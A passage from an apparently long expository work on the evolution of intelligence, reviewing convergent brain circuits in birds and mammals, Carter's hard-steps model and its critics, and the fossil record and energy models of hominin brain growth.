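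In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that bear on this dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) injected chick, gecko and mouse embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked neurons ended up. All three animals have a circuit in which one neuron receives sensory signals, a second combines them with others and a third sends the result out of the pallium. But chicks and mice build it in different orders. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, while in the mouse other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form combine the signals in the mouse but are not part of the circuit in the chick. A single stem cell in a mouse can produce every type of neuron in the circuit, whereas a chick needs at least two stem cells in different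 places. Geckos have two such circuits, one that forms in the mouse's order and one that forms in the chick's.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the team, compared them to the wings of birds and bats. The conclusion rests on the assumption that animals which inherit a circuit also inherit the way of building it. Two of the researchers had earlier found that this holds for the cerebellum, whose circuits form in much the same order across several species of birds, reptiles and mammals. But evolution can change how embryos build a structure without changing the structure, and the team admits that it can't rule this out. They think it less likely, partly because nobody has found the circuit in amphibians.

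The other two studies found more that birds and mammals share. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Most inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were of the same types in all three groups. Excitatory neurons had diverged, except in the regions around the hippocampus. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control genes in each type of cell. Inhibitory neurons were again very similar, while excitatory ones ranged from fairly similar to quite different. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have inherited many of the same parts and assembled at least some of them independently. Specialists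 still disagree about whether the results favour Puelles or Karten. Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, Onur Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the chick, gecko and mouse study, said that both were right.

The dispute has limited bearing on the count. Chickens, geckos and mice all have these circuits, and none is known for high intelligence. Even if the common ancestor had the circuit too, the large forebrains of crows and apes evolved long after the two lines split. The three studies can show how much had to evolve twice. If the circuit evolved only once, it may have been an improbable step that intelligent birds and mammals both depend on. If it evolved more than once, evolution can repeat it, at least in animals that already have a pallium.

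### Would evolution do it again?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 508 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought nobody could have predicted which of its animals would survive, so a second run would have had different survivors. One of them, a small swimmer called *Pikaia*, looked like an early relative of the vertebrates. If that line had died out, there would have been no fish or apes.

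Simon Conway Morris had studied the same fossils, and Gould's book drew on his work, but he reached the opposite conclusion in *Life's Solution* (2003). He argued that few designs work well, so whichever lineages survive will tend to evolve the same ones. Sabre-toothed predators, for instance, appeared among both cats and relatives of marsupials. He thought something like a human was nearly inevitable on a planet like Earth, though such planets might be very rare.

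In 1988, Richard Lenski started a small version of Gould's experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, all from the same strain. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, so these changes were repeatable. But only one evolved the ability to live on citrate, a chemical in their broth that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present, and it took more than 30,000 generations. When Zachary Blount restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken after about generation 20,000, which suggests that it depended on an earlier chance mutation.

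Lineweaver thinks that human intelligence depended on accidents. He calls the opposing view the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which apes develop human-like intelligence once humans have lost it. He argues that a rise in brain size along the line leading to humans is not evidence of a general trend, because we chose to measure the trait in which we are extreme. Plotting nose length along the line leading to elephants would also show a steady rise. He also argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, other species should have evolved it, yet by his reckoning dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope.

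His point about choosing the trait afterwards is correct. But his claim that the brains of monkeys and apes stayed about the same relative size after they split from our line fits badly with later evidence for growth on most branches of the primate tree. He also goes too far when he infers that if humans are unique on Earth, they must be alone in the universe. Even if something like human intelligence evolved around only one star in a million, a galaxy of 300 billion stars would contain 300,000 cases.

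In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between Gould's and Conway Morris's. He largely sides with Gould about body plans, and he discounts convergence that depends on shared developmental machinery. But he argues that brains able to form a picture of their surroundings evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, so the evolution of some kind of mind was not just luck. He thinks the cumulative culture behind human technology depended much more on luck. The evidence from living animals fits Powell's view better than either Gould's or Conway Morris's.

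### One count for cognition and another for technology

Complex cognition has evolved at least twice, in vertebrates and in cephalopods, whose common ancestor had hardly any brain. Among vertebrates, birds, elephants, toothed whales and primates probably each reached a high level separately, which makes about five origins including cephalopods. The four vertebrate origins are less independent because they all started from a vertebrate brain. Complex cognition therefore seems fairly easy to evolve once animals with neurons exist, though it is still uncommon. The biologist Ernst Mayr, replying to Carl Sagan, counted more than 28 main divisions of the animal kingdom, or phyla, and found intelligence in one, with cephalopods as a doubtful second. Counting these origins doesn't show how likely neurons or animals were to evolve in the first place, which limits its use for estimating how hard it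 is to build artificial intelligence.

Technological intelligence has evolved once. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools, but they were so closely related to humans that they hardly count as a second origin. Some researchers take the single origin as a sign of a hard step, a necessary transition that would be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) calls the basis for this inference uncertain, because tool use and some other foundations of human intelligence occur in other species. Humans may also be preventing other species from evolving technological intelligence, but that can't explain why none did in the more than 300 million years that vertebrates lived on land before humans appeared.

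Some of these failures might be explained by something the animal lacks. Dolphins have no hands and can't light fires under water, and most octopuses are too short-lived and solitary to teach their offspring anything. This kind of explanation works less well for elephants, which live for decades in close social groups and have trunks precise enough to pick up a peanut.

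## Why did human intelligence appear so late?

The lack of a second technological species is one sign of how hard such intelligence is to evolve, and the late appearance of the only one may be another. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in roughly another billion years the heat, or a shortage of carbon dioxide for plants, will probably make the planet unfit for complex life. Humans therefore appeared after about four-fifths of Earth's habitable lifetime had passed.

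This is odd because the two timescales have no obvious connection. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, while the pace of evolution depends on mutation, selection and luck. Evolution might have produced intelligent animals within 50 million years, or it might typically need a million billion years, in which case they would almost never appear. On Earth, it took nearly all of the planet's habitable period.

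### Carter's argument

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed this coincidence in 1983. He compared the lifetime of the Sun with the average time that observers like us would need to evolve on a planet like Earth if it stayed habitable forever. Daniel Mills and colleagues go through his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

If the average time intelligence takes to evolve is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, observers usually appear early, and we should find ourselves on a young Earth. Carter rejected this possibility because he could think of no reason why our arrival would have been greatly delayed.

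If the average time for intelligence to evolve is about equal to the Sun's lifetime, the timing of our appearance is unsurprising, but the match between a biological timescale and an astronomical one is a coincidence. Carter thought such a coincidence so implausible that he would consider this possibility only if the alternatives failed.

The remaining possibility is that observers take much longer to evolve, on average, than the Sun's lifetime. Most planets would then never produce observers. Any that do must produce them before their star makes the planet uninhabitable, and the observers will probably appear after much of the available time has passed. The observation selection effect would then explain why we appeared so late. Carter accepted this possibility and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

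This argument by elimination depends on how well it rules out the alternatives. A close match between the timescales is improbable only if the average time could have been almost anything across many powers of ten, which is a judgement about how little we know. The argument also depends on nothing in the Earth's history having delayed us, which geologists now dispute.

### The hard-steps model

Carter then supposed that evolution must pass through a few hard steps on the way to observers, in a fixed order, while everything else happens quickly by comparison. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row. Someone with hundreds of throws will almost certainly do it, but someone with a dozen has only about a 24% chance, so the step is hard for them.

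Once the previous step has happened, each hard step has the same small chance of happening in any given year. If *n* hard steps all happen within the habitable lifetime *t_h*, the expected time of step *m* is

⟨t_m⟩ = m · t_h / (n + 1)

This formula does not include the improbability of the steps. Suppose a single step takes 100 billion years on average, and planets stay habitable for 5.5 billion. In any given million years, the step has about a one in 100,000 chance of happening. This chance is almost the same late in a planet's life as early, because the step has rarely happened already. So on the few planets where the step does happen, the dates are spread almost evenly over the habitable lifetime, and their average is close to the middle. If the average waiting time were 100 trillion years, about a thousandth as many planets would succeed, but their dates would be spread in the same way.

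When several hard steps all happen before a planet stops being habitable, their dates are distributed like random points on a line, taken in order. These *n* points divide the line into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The last stretch is the time from the arrival of observers to the end of habitability, so observers should expect to have about as much time left as a typical hard step took.

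Rearranging the formula for the last step shows that the best-fitting number of hard steps is the time already used divided by the time left. Carter originally assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's full 10 billion years of steady burning. With 4.5 billion years used and 5.5 billion left, that gives 0.8, or about one hard step. Later climate models cut the habitable lifetime to around 5.5 billion years, which leaves one billion and raises the estimate to 4.5 steps, though nothing about the biology changed. If the biosphere has 1.9 billion years left, the upper end of the range that Mills and colleagues report, the estimate falls to 2.4.

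Even if we knew how long the Earth will stay habitable, the date when human intelligence appeared would be weak evidence about how many hard steps its evolution required. If the Earth has one billion habitable years left, human intelligence is only 2.2 times as likely to appear around now with five hard steps as with one.

### Candidates for the hard steps

In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed that a hard step must have happened only once in the history of life, since a second origin would suggest the step was not very improbable. Image-forming eyes were not a hard step by this test, since they evolved perhaps 40 times.

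Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps, merging steps that overlapped. Five candidates came up most often.

| Candidate | Approximate date | Lists that include it | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | at least 3.5 billion years ago | 8 of 8 | it may have happened soon after the oceans formed |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | before 2.4 billion years ago | 5 of 8 | the first organisms to do it may have crowded out later ones |
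| Complex cells | by 1.65 billion years ago | 6 of 8 | similar cells may have evolved and died out |
| Animals with many cells | 800 million years ago | 4 of 8 | at least four other lineages evolved complex bodies |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 8 of 8 | other hominins may have come close |

Carter's 2007 list has six steps, including sexual reproduction as a separate step about 1.2 billion years ago. He would reduce the number to five if life began on Earth and keep six if it began on Mars, which he thought plausible.

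Researchers also check whether the timing of the candidates fits the model. Hanson (1998) argued in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the hard steps and the time remaining should all have similar durations. Watson (2008) found that some major transitions in the history of life were consistent with even spacing. The gaps between the five popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

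The gaps are more regular than the model predicts, although their even spacing looks like a success for it. Random events tend to cluster, so if five steps were timed at random, the longest of the four gaps between them would be at most three times the shortest only 10% of the time, and at most twice the shortest only 3% of the time. The regularity may be partly because researchers have used even spacing to choose the candidate steps. Watson, for example, discounts several early transitions because they are too close together for more than one of them to be hard. Even spacing isn't strong evidence for the model when it was used to help choose the steps.

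### How improbable were the steps?

Earlier researchers approached Carter's question by assuming that the steps were hard and estimating how many there were, with answers as high as twelve. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) instead fixed the number of steps and estimated how long each would typically take.

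They considered the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They assumed that the average waiting time for each could be anywhere from a few minutes, about how long the fastest bacteria take to divide, to ten billion billion years, with every power of ten equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using dates from the fossil record. They divided the probability of those dates by the probability that all four steps would happen before the Earth became uninhabitable, because observers can see only histories in which all four did.

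Before the update, there was an 18% probability that waiting times were short enough to give an Earth-like planet at least a 1% chance of producing intelligence. After the update, that probability was 0.03%, and there was about an 89% probability that waiting times were so long that intelligence would appear on fewer than one such planet in a trillion trillion. In that case, we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

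The two results have different foundations. The dates count strongly against quick steps, since a step that typically takes a million years is very unlikely to take a billion. But we would expect much the same dates whether a step typically takes a trillion years or a billion billion, for the same reason that the improbability drops out of Carter's formula. The most extreme odds therefore come from the upper end of the range of typical times that the researchers chose at the start. If no step could typically take longer than about 16 billion years, there would be a 10% probability that intelligence evolves on more than a tenth of Earth-like planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable, because some steps may have needed a precise combination of rare changes. If a step needs *N* features that could each go either way, the chance of getting the right combination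 falls as 2^(−*N*), but nobody knows *N* for any of the four steps.

Charles Lineweaver reviewed the work in the journal Inference. According to Hanson's reply in the same journal, Lineweaver seemed to accept the low odds for Earth but denied that they apply elsewhere, because life on other planets may not go through the same transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if a much easier route to intelligence existed, most observers would have taken it, and we should expect to find it in our own past. Like Carter's first elimination, this answer depends on treating ourselves as typical observers.

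Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model also predicts that planets around red dwarf stars are bad for complex life, which astronomers could check. A red dwarf can last a trillion years, and a planet with 200 times as long for evolution would be 200^*n* times as likely to complete *n* hard steps, or 40,000 times as likely for two steps. If red dwarf planets were as hospitable as the Earth, nearly all observers would live on them, but we do not. These planets may be less hospitable because of flares, or perhaps because one side always faces the star.

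Hanson had already extended the idea of hard steps beyond the present. His "Great Filter" is whatever stops almost all dead matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through its galaxy. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) lists his nine stages, from a suitable star system to colonisation beyond the home planet. If the improbable stages are behind us, we are rare and lucky, but if they are ahead, our prospects are poor. Some people would therefore take fossils on Mars as bad news, because they would suggest that life starts easily. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that the hardest stages were the genetic code and symbolic language, because a code is useless without something to interpret it.

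### Waiting for the planet

In Carter's model, only chance delays evolution. Watson points out that the Earth also had to change, which took a long time. Bacteria may have been producing oxygen 2.9 billion years ago, but iron, volcanic gases and other substances kept removing it, and it did not build up in the air until about 2.45 billion years ago. Complex cells then took more than a billion years to diversify. Watson thinks that their descendants, including fungi and algae in lichen-like partnerships, eventually spread over the continents and broke down rock. This would have drawn carbon dioxide from the air and helped cause the global glaciations that came shortly before large animals appeared.

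He adds these waits to the model as periods in which the next step cannot happen. If they total Δ, the expected time of the last step is

⟨t_n⟩ = (n · t_h + Δ) / (n + 1)

The original formula still applies once the waits are subtracted. The best-fitting number of steps is the habitable time before humans appeared, minus the waits, divided by the habitable time left after. Watson takes humans to have arrived 80% of the way through a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years. That gives four hard steps without waits, and between two and three with 1.5 billion years of waiting. He thinks the most likely candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other apes. He includes the last because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

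Mills and colleagues go further and propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. They argue that a trait that evolved only once was not necessarily unlikely to evolve, and that humans appeared late because the Earth could not support them earlier.

A step can look unique because the other examples died out. The ancestors of plants and many algae acquired their photosynthetic machinery by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium only about 100 million years ago. If the three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of them. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that supposedly unique innovations are more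 likely than repeated ones to be very ancient, as we would expect if evidence of the other examples had been lost over time.

A step can also be unique because the first success prevented a second. Early photosynthesisers may have occupied the available niches before any rival evolved the necessary chemistry. Some successes destroy the conditions that made them possible. Life probably needed air without oxygen to begin, and later organisms released oxygen into the air.

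These explanations are plausible, but they work best for microbes. A large-brained land animal is much more likely to leave a fossil than a failed cell from two billion years ago. Mills and colleagues suggest that we might not recognise an industrial civilisation that existed hundreds of millions of years ago. That is a reason to be cautious about what the record shows, but it is not evidence that such a civilisation existed.

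The second part of the case rests mainly on oxygen. The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. Oxygen has reliably been that high only for the past 400 to 420 million years. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. On these figures, humans could not have lived during the first 91% of Earth's history, however lucky their ancestors had been.

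The table uses Watson's rule to show how much the best-fitting number of hard steps depends on assumptions about how long evolution had to wait and how long the Earth will stay habitable.

| Time that evolution spent waiting | 1.0 billion years left | 1.9 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 billion years, as Watson assumes | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 4.1 billion years, until the air could support humans | 0.4 | 0.2 |

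In the bottom row, humans appeared less than a third of the way through the period in which they could have lived. They were therefore not late, and their timing gives no reason to think that hard steps occurred during that period.

Carter had considered this kind of objection in 2007. He replied that organisms produced the oxygen, so if their evolution was a hard step, the long wait for oxygen was partly due to chance. Mills and colleagues agree that much depends on this. They think that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, the rise to modern levels may have been only a matter of time, but they concede that the rise could itself have been improbable.

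If geology determined when the major transitions happened, Hanson sees no reason in *Life Without Hard Steps?* why the gaps between them should be roughly equal, or why they should match the time the Earth has left. The regular gaps are weak evidence, for the reasons above, but the match with the time left is harder to dismiss, because the Sun's lifetime doesn't depend on which transitions we list. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth may have developed slowly and that oxygen could rise faster on other planets. But then most observers should appear earlier in their planets' lives than we did, which leaves Carter's original puzzle unexplained.

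Catastrophes may also have delayed human intelligence. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend Carter's model to include disasters that undo an evolutionary step, which then has to happen again.

Watson's version seems the most reasonable of these accounts. Oxygen must explain some of the delay, since animals could not have evolved without it. But it doesn't explain why no technological species evolved for 400 million years after the air became breathable. His figure of two or three steps is rough, because it depends on estimated waits that could easily be wrong by half a billion years.

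### What would settle it

Telescopes may soon provide evidence from other planets. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a hard step, astronomers should find almost no planets with air like the Earth's, even if many have air like that of the early Earth, when life was only microbial. If there were no hard steps, oxygen should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Some chemical reactions produce oxygen without life, so oxygen alone would not prove that a planet has life. Finding it with methane would be stronger evidence, because the gases react with each other and something has to keep replacing them.

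Finding such oxygen would remove photosynthesis from the list of hard steps, but it would not refute the hard-steps hypothesis, as Watson suggests it might, because complex cells or human intelligence could still be hard. A lack of oxygen would not prove that photosynthesis is improbable either, because rocks and volcanic gases on most planets might absorb oxygen for longer than they did on Earth.

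*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes microfossils from northern Australia that Emmanuelle Javaux interprets as complex cells. Some are hundreds of millions of years older than any found before. If she is right, complex cells appeared soon after oxygen did, as one would expect if a lack of oxygen had been holding them back. A hard step can also happen early by luck, so the fossils would make this explanation more likely without proving it. Donoghue and colleagues also report a model by Horne and colleagues in which the earlier photosynthesis evolves, the longer oxygen takes to build up. If the model is right, the timing of oxygen's rise depended more on conditions on the planet than on when photosynthesis evolved.

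The most decisive discovery would be that one of the steps happened twice independently. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a single second origin would rule out extremely long waiting times for that step. By contrast, moving the estimated origin of complex cells back to three billion years ago would still allow an average wait of more than a trillion years.

### Life's early start

An early date might matter more for the origin of life than for any other step. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compares the hypothesis that life typically starts quickly on planets like the Earth with the hypothesis that it typically takes longer to start than such planets last. His calculation allows for the fact that observers who evolve slowly must come from planets where life started early. Fossils 3.7 billion years old favour a quick start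 by at least 3.8 to 1, and carbon traces 4.1 billion years old by 8.7 to 1. A recent genetic study put the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago, 200 million years after the oceans formed. This date raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence.

Kipping warns that the new date may turn out to be wrong and that planets like the Earth may be rare. His result also depends on treating everything between the first life and intelligence as a single step. More hard steps would leave less time for each, so life would have to start earlier on any planet that produced observers. If the origin of life was the first of two hard steps in 5.3 billion years, it would come within the first 200 million years about 7% of the time, or about 17% if it was the first of five. The early start is evidence that life starts easily, but someone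 who began with odds of 100 to 1 against that would still put them at about 8 to 1 against after accepting Kipping's figure.

Daniel Whitmire has challenged the assumption behind all these corrections, that our own existence is no evidence of how probable life is. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, explain his objection with a coin that has landed heads ten times in a row. To judge whether the coin is fair, we ask how probable ten heads were before the tosses, rather than treating them as certain because they have already happened. Whitmire thinks we should treat life on Earth the same way. Baak and Snoek apply this reasoning to the observable universe and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the expected number of communicating civilisations in it is at least 0.051.

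If Whitmire is right, the extreme improbabilities disappear. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that without their correction for the selection effect, their model almost guarantees that every transition happens within 100 billion years. But the coin is a poor comparison, because whoever tossed it would also have been there to see tails, while nobody is on a lifeless planet to observe the failure. Baak and Snoek partly avoid this problem by asking only whether the universe we can see would contain anyone at all. Even so, if the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, observers could exist somewhere even if the odds were far lower, and they would all see at least one civilisation, their own.

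### Late cells and late minds

Most of the delay came before there were any brains. Animals diverged from other lineages about 3.7 billion years into Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. If the hard steps were photosynthesis and complex cells, those steps mainly explain why humans arrived so late, and the route from simple animals to humans might have been fairly easy. However, no other land animal has developed technology, which is separate evidence that this last stretch was also hard. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have used the same timings to ask how hard it would be to engineer intelligence, which would not require evolving cells first.

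The late appearance of human intelligence is therefore evidence about how hard the human level is to reach, though it is less direct than it first appears. It provides no direct evidence about intelligence beyond that level, because Carter's formula has no term for what observers might build or become after they arrive.

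## Why did human brains grow, and why did they stop?

Hominin brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years and then stopped growing. Researchers estimate brain size by measuring the inside of fossil skulls, which is slightly larger than the brain. Growth could have stopped because of a physical limit on brains, or only because a larger brain needed more food.

### The fossil record

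The earliest hominins, about seven million years ago, had brains of around 350 millilitres (ml), according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. For *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) compiled volumes for 985 skulls of hominins and earlier apes. They found that *Australopithecus* brains stayed at about 450 ml from 3.5 to 2 million years ago. Growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago, to a rate that would more than double brain volume in a million years, then slowed about 1.5 million years ago to around 55% per million years.

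The table's volumes for *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the early Neanderthals come from *Why did the human brain size evolve* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025). Those for late Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* come from *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), and those for the two small-brained species at the bottom come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Many of the dates are commonly used round figures.

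| Group | Approximate time before present | Typical volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | 7 million years | 350 ml |
| *Australopithecus* | 3.5 to 2 million years | 450 ml |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.6 million years | 500 to 800 ml |
| *Homo erectus* in Asia | 1.6 million to 100,000 years | 1,000 ml |
| Early Neanderthals (Sima de los Huesos, Spain) | 400,000 years | 1,240 ml |
| Late Neanderthals | 115,000 to 40,000 years | 1,460 ml |
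| *Homo sapiens* before farming | 300,000 to 12,000 years | 1,460 ml |
| *Homo sapiens* today | present | 1,330 ml (disputed) |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 years | 465 to 610 ml |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 years | 430 ml |

### Steady growth or jumps?

In the table, brain size seems to rise in steps from one species to the next. In the 1970s Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that evolution often works this way, with species changing quickly when they form and very little afterwards. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues tested this on 285 skulls by separating change within each species from differences between species. Many of the dates, body weights and species labels are uncertain, so they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with different plausible values.

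Within species, later skulls held larger brains for their body mass. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict its relative brain size, though it should have if brains grew mainly when species formed. Growth was also faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. However, 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass estimate, so the researchers gave each a random value from the range for its species, taking account of period and region where they had enough specimens. Random values hide any real link between brain and body size within a species, so part of the apparent growth in relative brain size may have been growth in body size.

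*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) groups skulls into 100,000-year periods and finds two phases of growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change in between. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also describes long periods without growth. These pauses are compatible with growth within species, because a trend line fitted through a species' whole history would not show them. There is fairly good evidence that brains grew within species, but weaker evidence that they grew steadily.

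Gingerich also estimates that average brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is similar to how fast traits change in living populations. If all these changes had been increases, brains would have grown far faster than the fossils show. Increases and decreases must have nearly cancelled out for most of that time, as the guppy experiment also suggested.

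### Energy for a larger brain

According to *Man the Fat Hunter*, the brain uses 20 to 25% of an adult's energy and 70 to 75% of a newborn's. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler asked how hominins could fuel such a large brain, since resting humans seemed to use no more energy than other mammals of their size. They noticed that the human gut has about 60% of the mass expected for a primate of our size, and that the energy saved roughly matches what the extra brain tissue uses. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis is that richer food, such as meat, let the gut shrink, which freed energy for the brain.

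The guppies with large brains and small guts fit this hypothesis, but mammals generally don't. In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared the organs of 100 mammal species and found that those with larger brains did not have smaller guts, after adjusting for fat-free body mass. Larger-brained mammals did carry less fat, perhaps because a good brain and a store of fat are alternative protections against starvation. In 2016 Herman Pontzer and colleagues found that humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees of the same body size would. Our ancestors therefore raised their total energy use, so a smaller gut need not have freed all the energy that a larger brain required. A smaller gut could still have helped in the human lineage, but guts don't fossilise, so researchers can only guess at their size from ribs and hips.

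Another hypothesis is that the energy a mother can supply during pregnancy and nursing limits the size of her offspring's brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* finds good support for this in apes and humans, though no energy hypothesis holds across all mammals. Richard Wrangham has proposed that cooking provided the extra energy, but most of the clear evidence of regular fire use comes from the last 400,000 years, long after brains began to grow.

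More food alone would not have produced a larger brain. Hominins could have used the extra energy to have more children, so something must have made a larger brain the better use of it.

### What made larger brains worthwhile?

There are three main proposals for why human brains grew. Hominins may have needed larger brains to find and process difficult foods, to compete and cooperate with one another, or to learn from others. Learning from others could create a feedback loop, because good learners accumulate knowledge, and having more knowledge to learn makes learning well more useful.

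Researchers have mostly tested these proposals by comparing living primates. In the 1990s Robin Dunbar found that primates in larger groups had a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, while the share of fruit in their diet and the size of their range made no difference. This persuaded many sceptics that social life was almost the only cause of primate brain growth (Stout 2018, *History or Science*). In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in a larger sample that diet predicted brain size but group size did not. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues then found effects of both diet and sociality (2022, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*).

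Even if these studies agreed, they could not show what caused what. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that brains might grow for some other reason and then allow animals to live in larger groups. The causes of brain growth in monkeys may also differ from the causes in hominins.

Feedback from learning should make brain growth accelerate. Püschel and colleagues found such acceleration within hominin species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) reports it between species. But a social arms race could also accelerate growth, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

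### An energy budget for the brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, instead calculated how large a brain should evolve under each hypothesis. In their model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows. A larger brain lets her learn and remember more skills, which bring in more energy. But a kilogram of brain uses about ten times as much energy as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. The model gives the division of energy that selection would favour.

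In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female can obtain energy in four ways: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. They searched for the mix of these that would produce the brain and body of a modern woman.

| Challenge | Best-fitting share | Effect on brain size in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Alone against nature (ecological) | about 60% | increases it |
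| With a partner against nature | about 30% | reduces it |
| Pair against pair | about 10% | usually reduces it |
| Individual against individual | about 0% | depends on how skill pays off |

These percentages are shares of the challenges a female faces, not of the growth each challenge caused. In the best-fitting case, ecological challenges cause all the growth and social ones hold it back. Cooperation reduces brain size because a female can rely on her partner's skills and save energy on her own brain. Competition can start an arms race, but as rivals become more skilled, further brain growth brings in less and less energy. Eventually a female does better by reproducing early with a small brain, and the arms race collapses.

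Human-sized brains evolve in the model only if learning remains highly beneficial as skills accumulate. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, since a young person among skilled adults doesn't quickly run out of useful things to learn. But McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that they did not model culture. He adds that some results are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success.

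The model fits adult brain and body sizes almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because the researchers chose the shares to match those two numbers. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that they also adjusted five other values by hand to match how people grow. The model fits brain growth less well. In it, Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early, and the brains of *Homo habilis* swing between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling.

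*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses a later version of the model and concludes that selection did not favour large brains directly. This follows largely from the model's assumption that survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles. Brains grow in the model because genes that lead to more follicles later in life also lead to larger brains. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the large brain a by-product. But the brain supplies the skills that bring in the energy for reproduction, so it would count as an adaptation by Buss and colleagues' definition.

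The model's most useful result is that an arms race need not produce large brains once we count the energy they use. Its estimate of 60% is much less certain, because nobody has measured how early hominins divided their time between these challenges.

### The plateau

Brain size in *Homo sapiens* shows no overall trend from 300,000 years ago to the end of the last ice age, and both sides in the dispute about a later decline accept this. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found that the earliest *Homo sapiens* already had brains of modern size, but that the modern rounded shape appeared only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The date of the plateau is less certain than this suggests, because there are few early skulls and Püschel and colleagues found that brains in our species kept growing relative to body mass. That could have happened without any increase in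 brain size if bodies became smaller.

Neanderthals reached about the same average brain volume on a separate branch. The average for late Neanderthals comes from only 14 skulls, so the true figure could be about 100 ml higher or lower. Some individuals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700 ml. But Neanderthals had heavier bodies than we do. Their brains were 5.3 times as large as expected for their body size, compared with 5.9 times for ours, according to the figures González-Forero and Gardner used.

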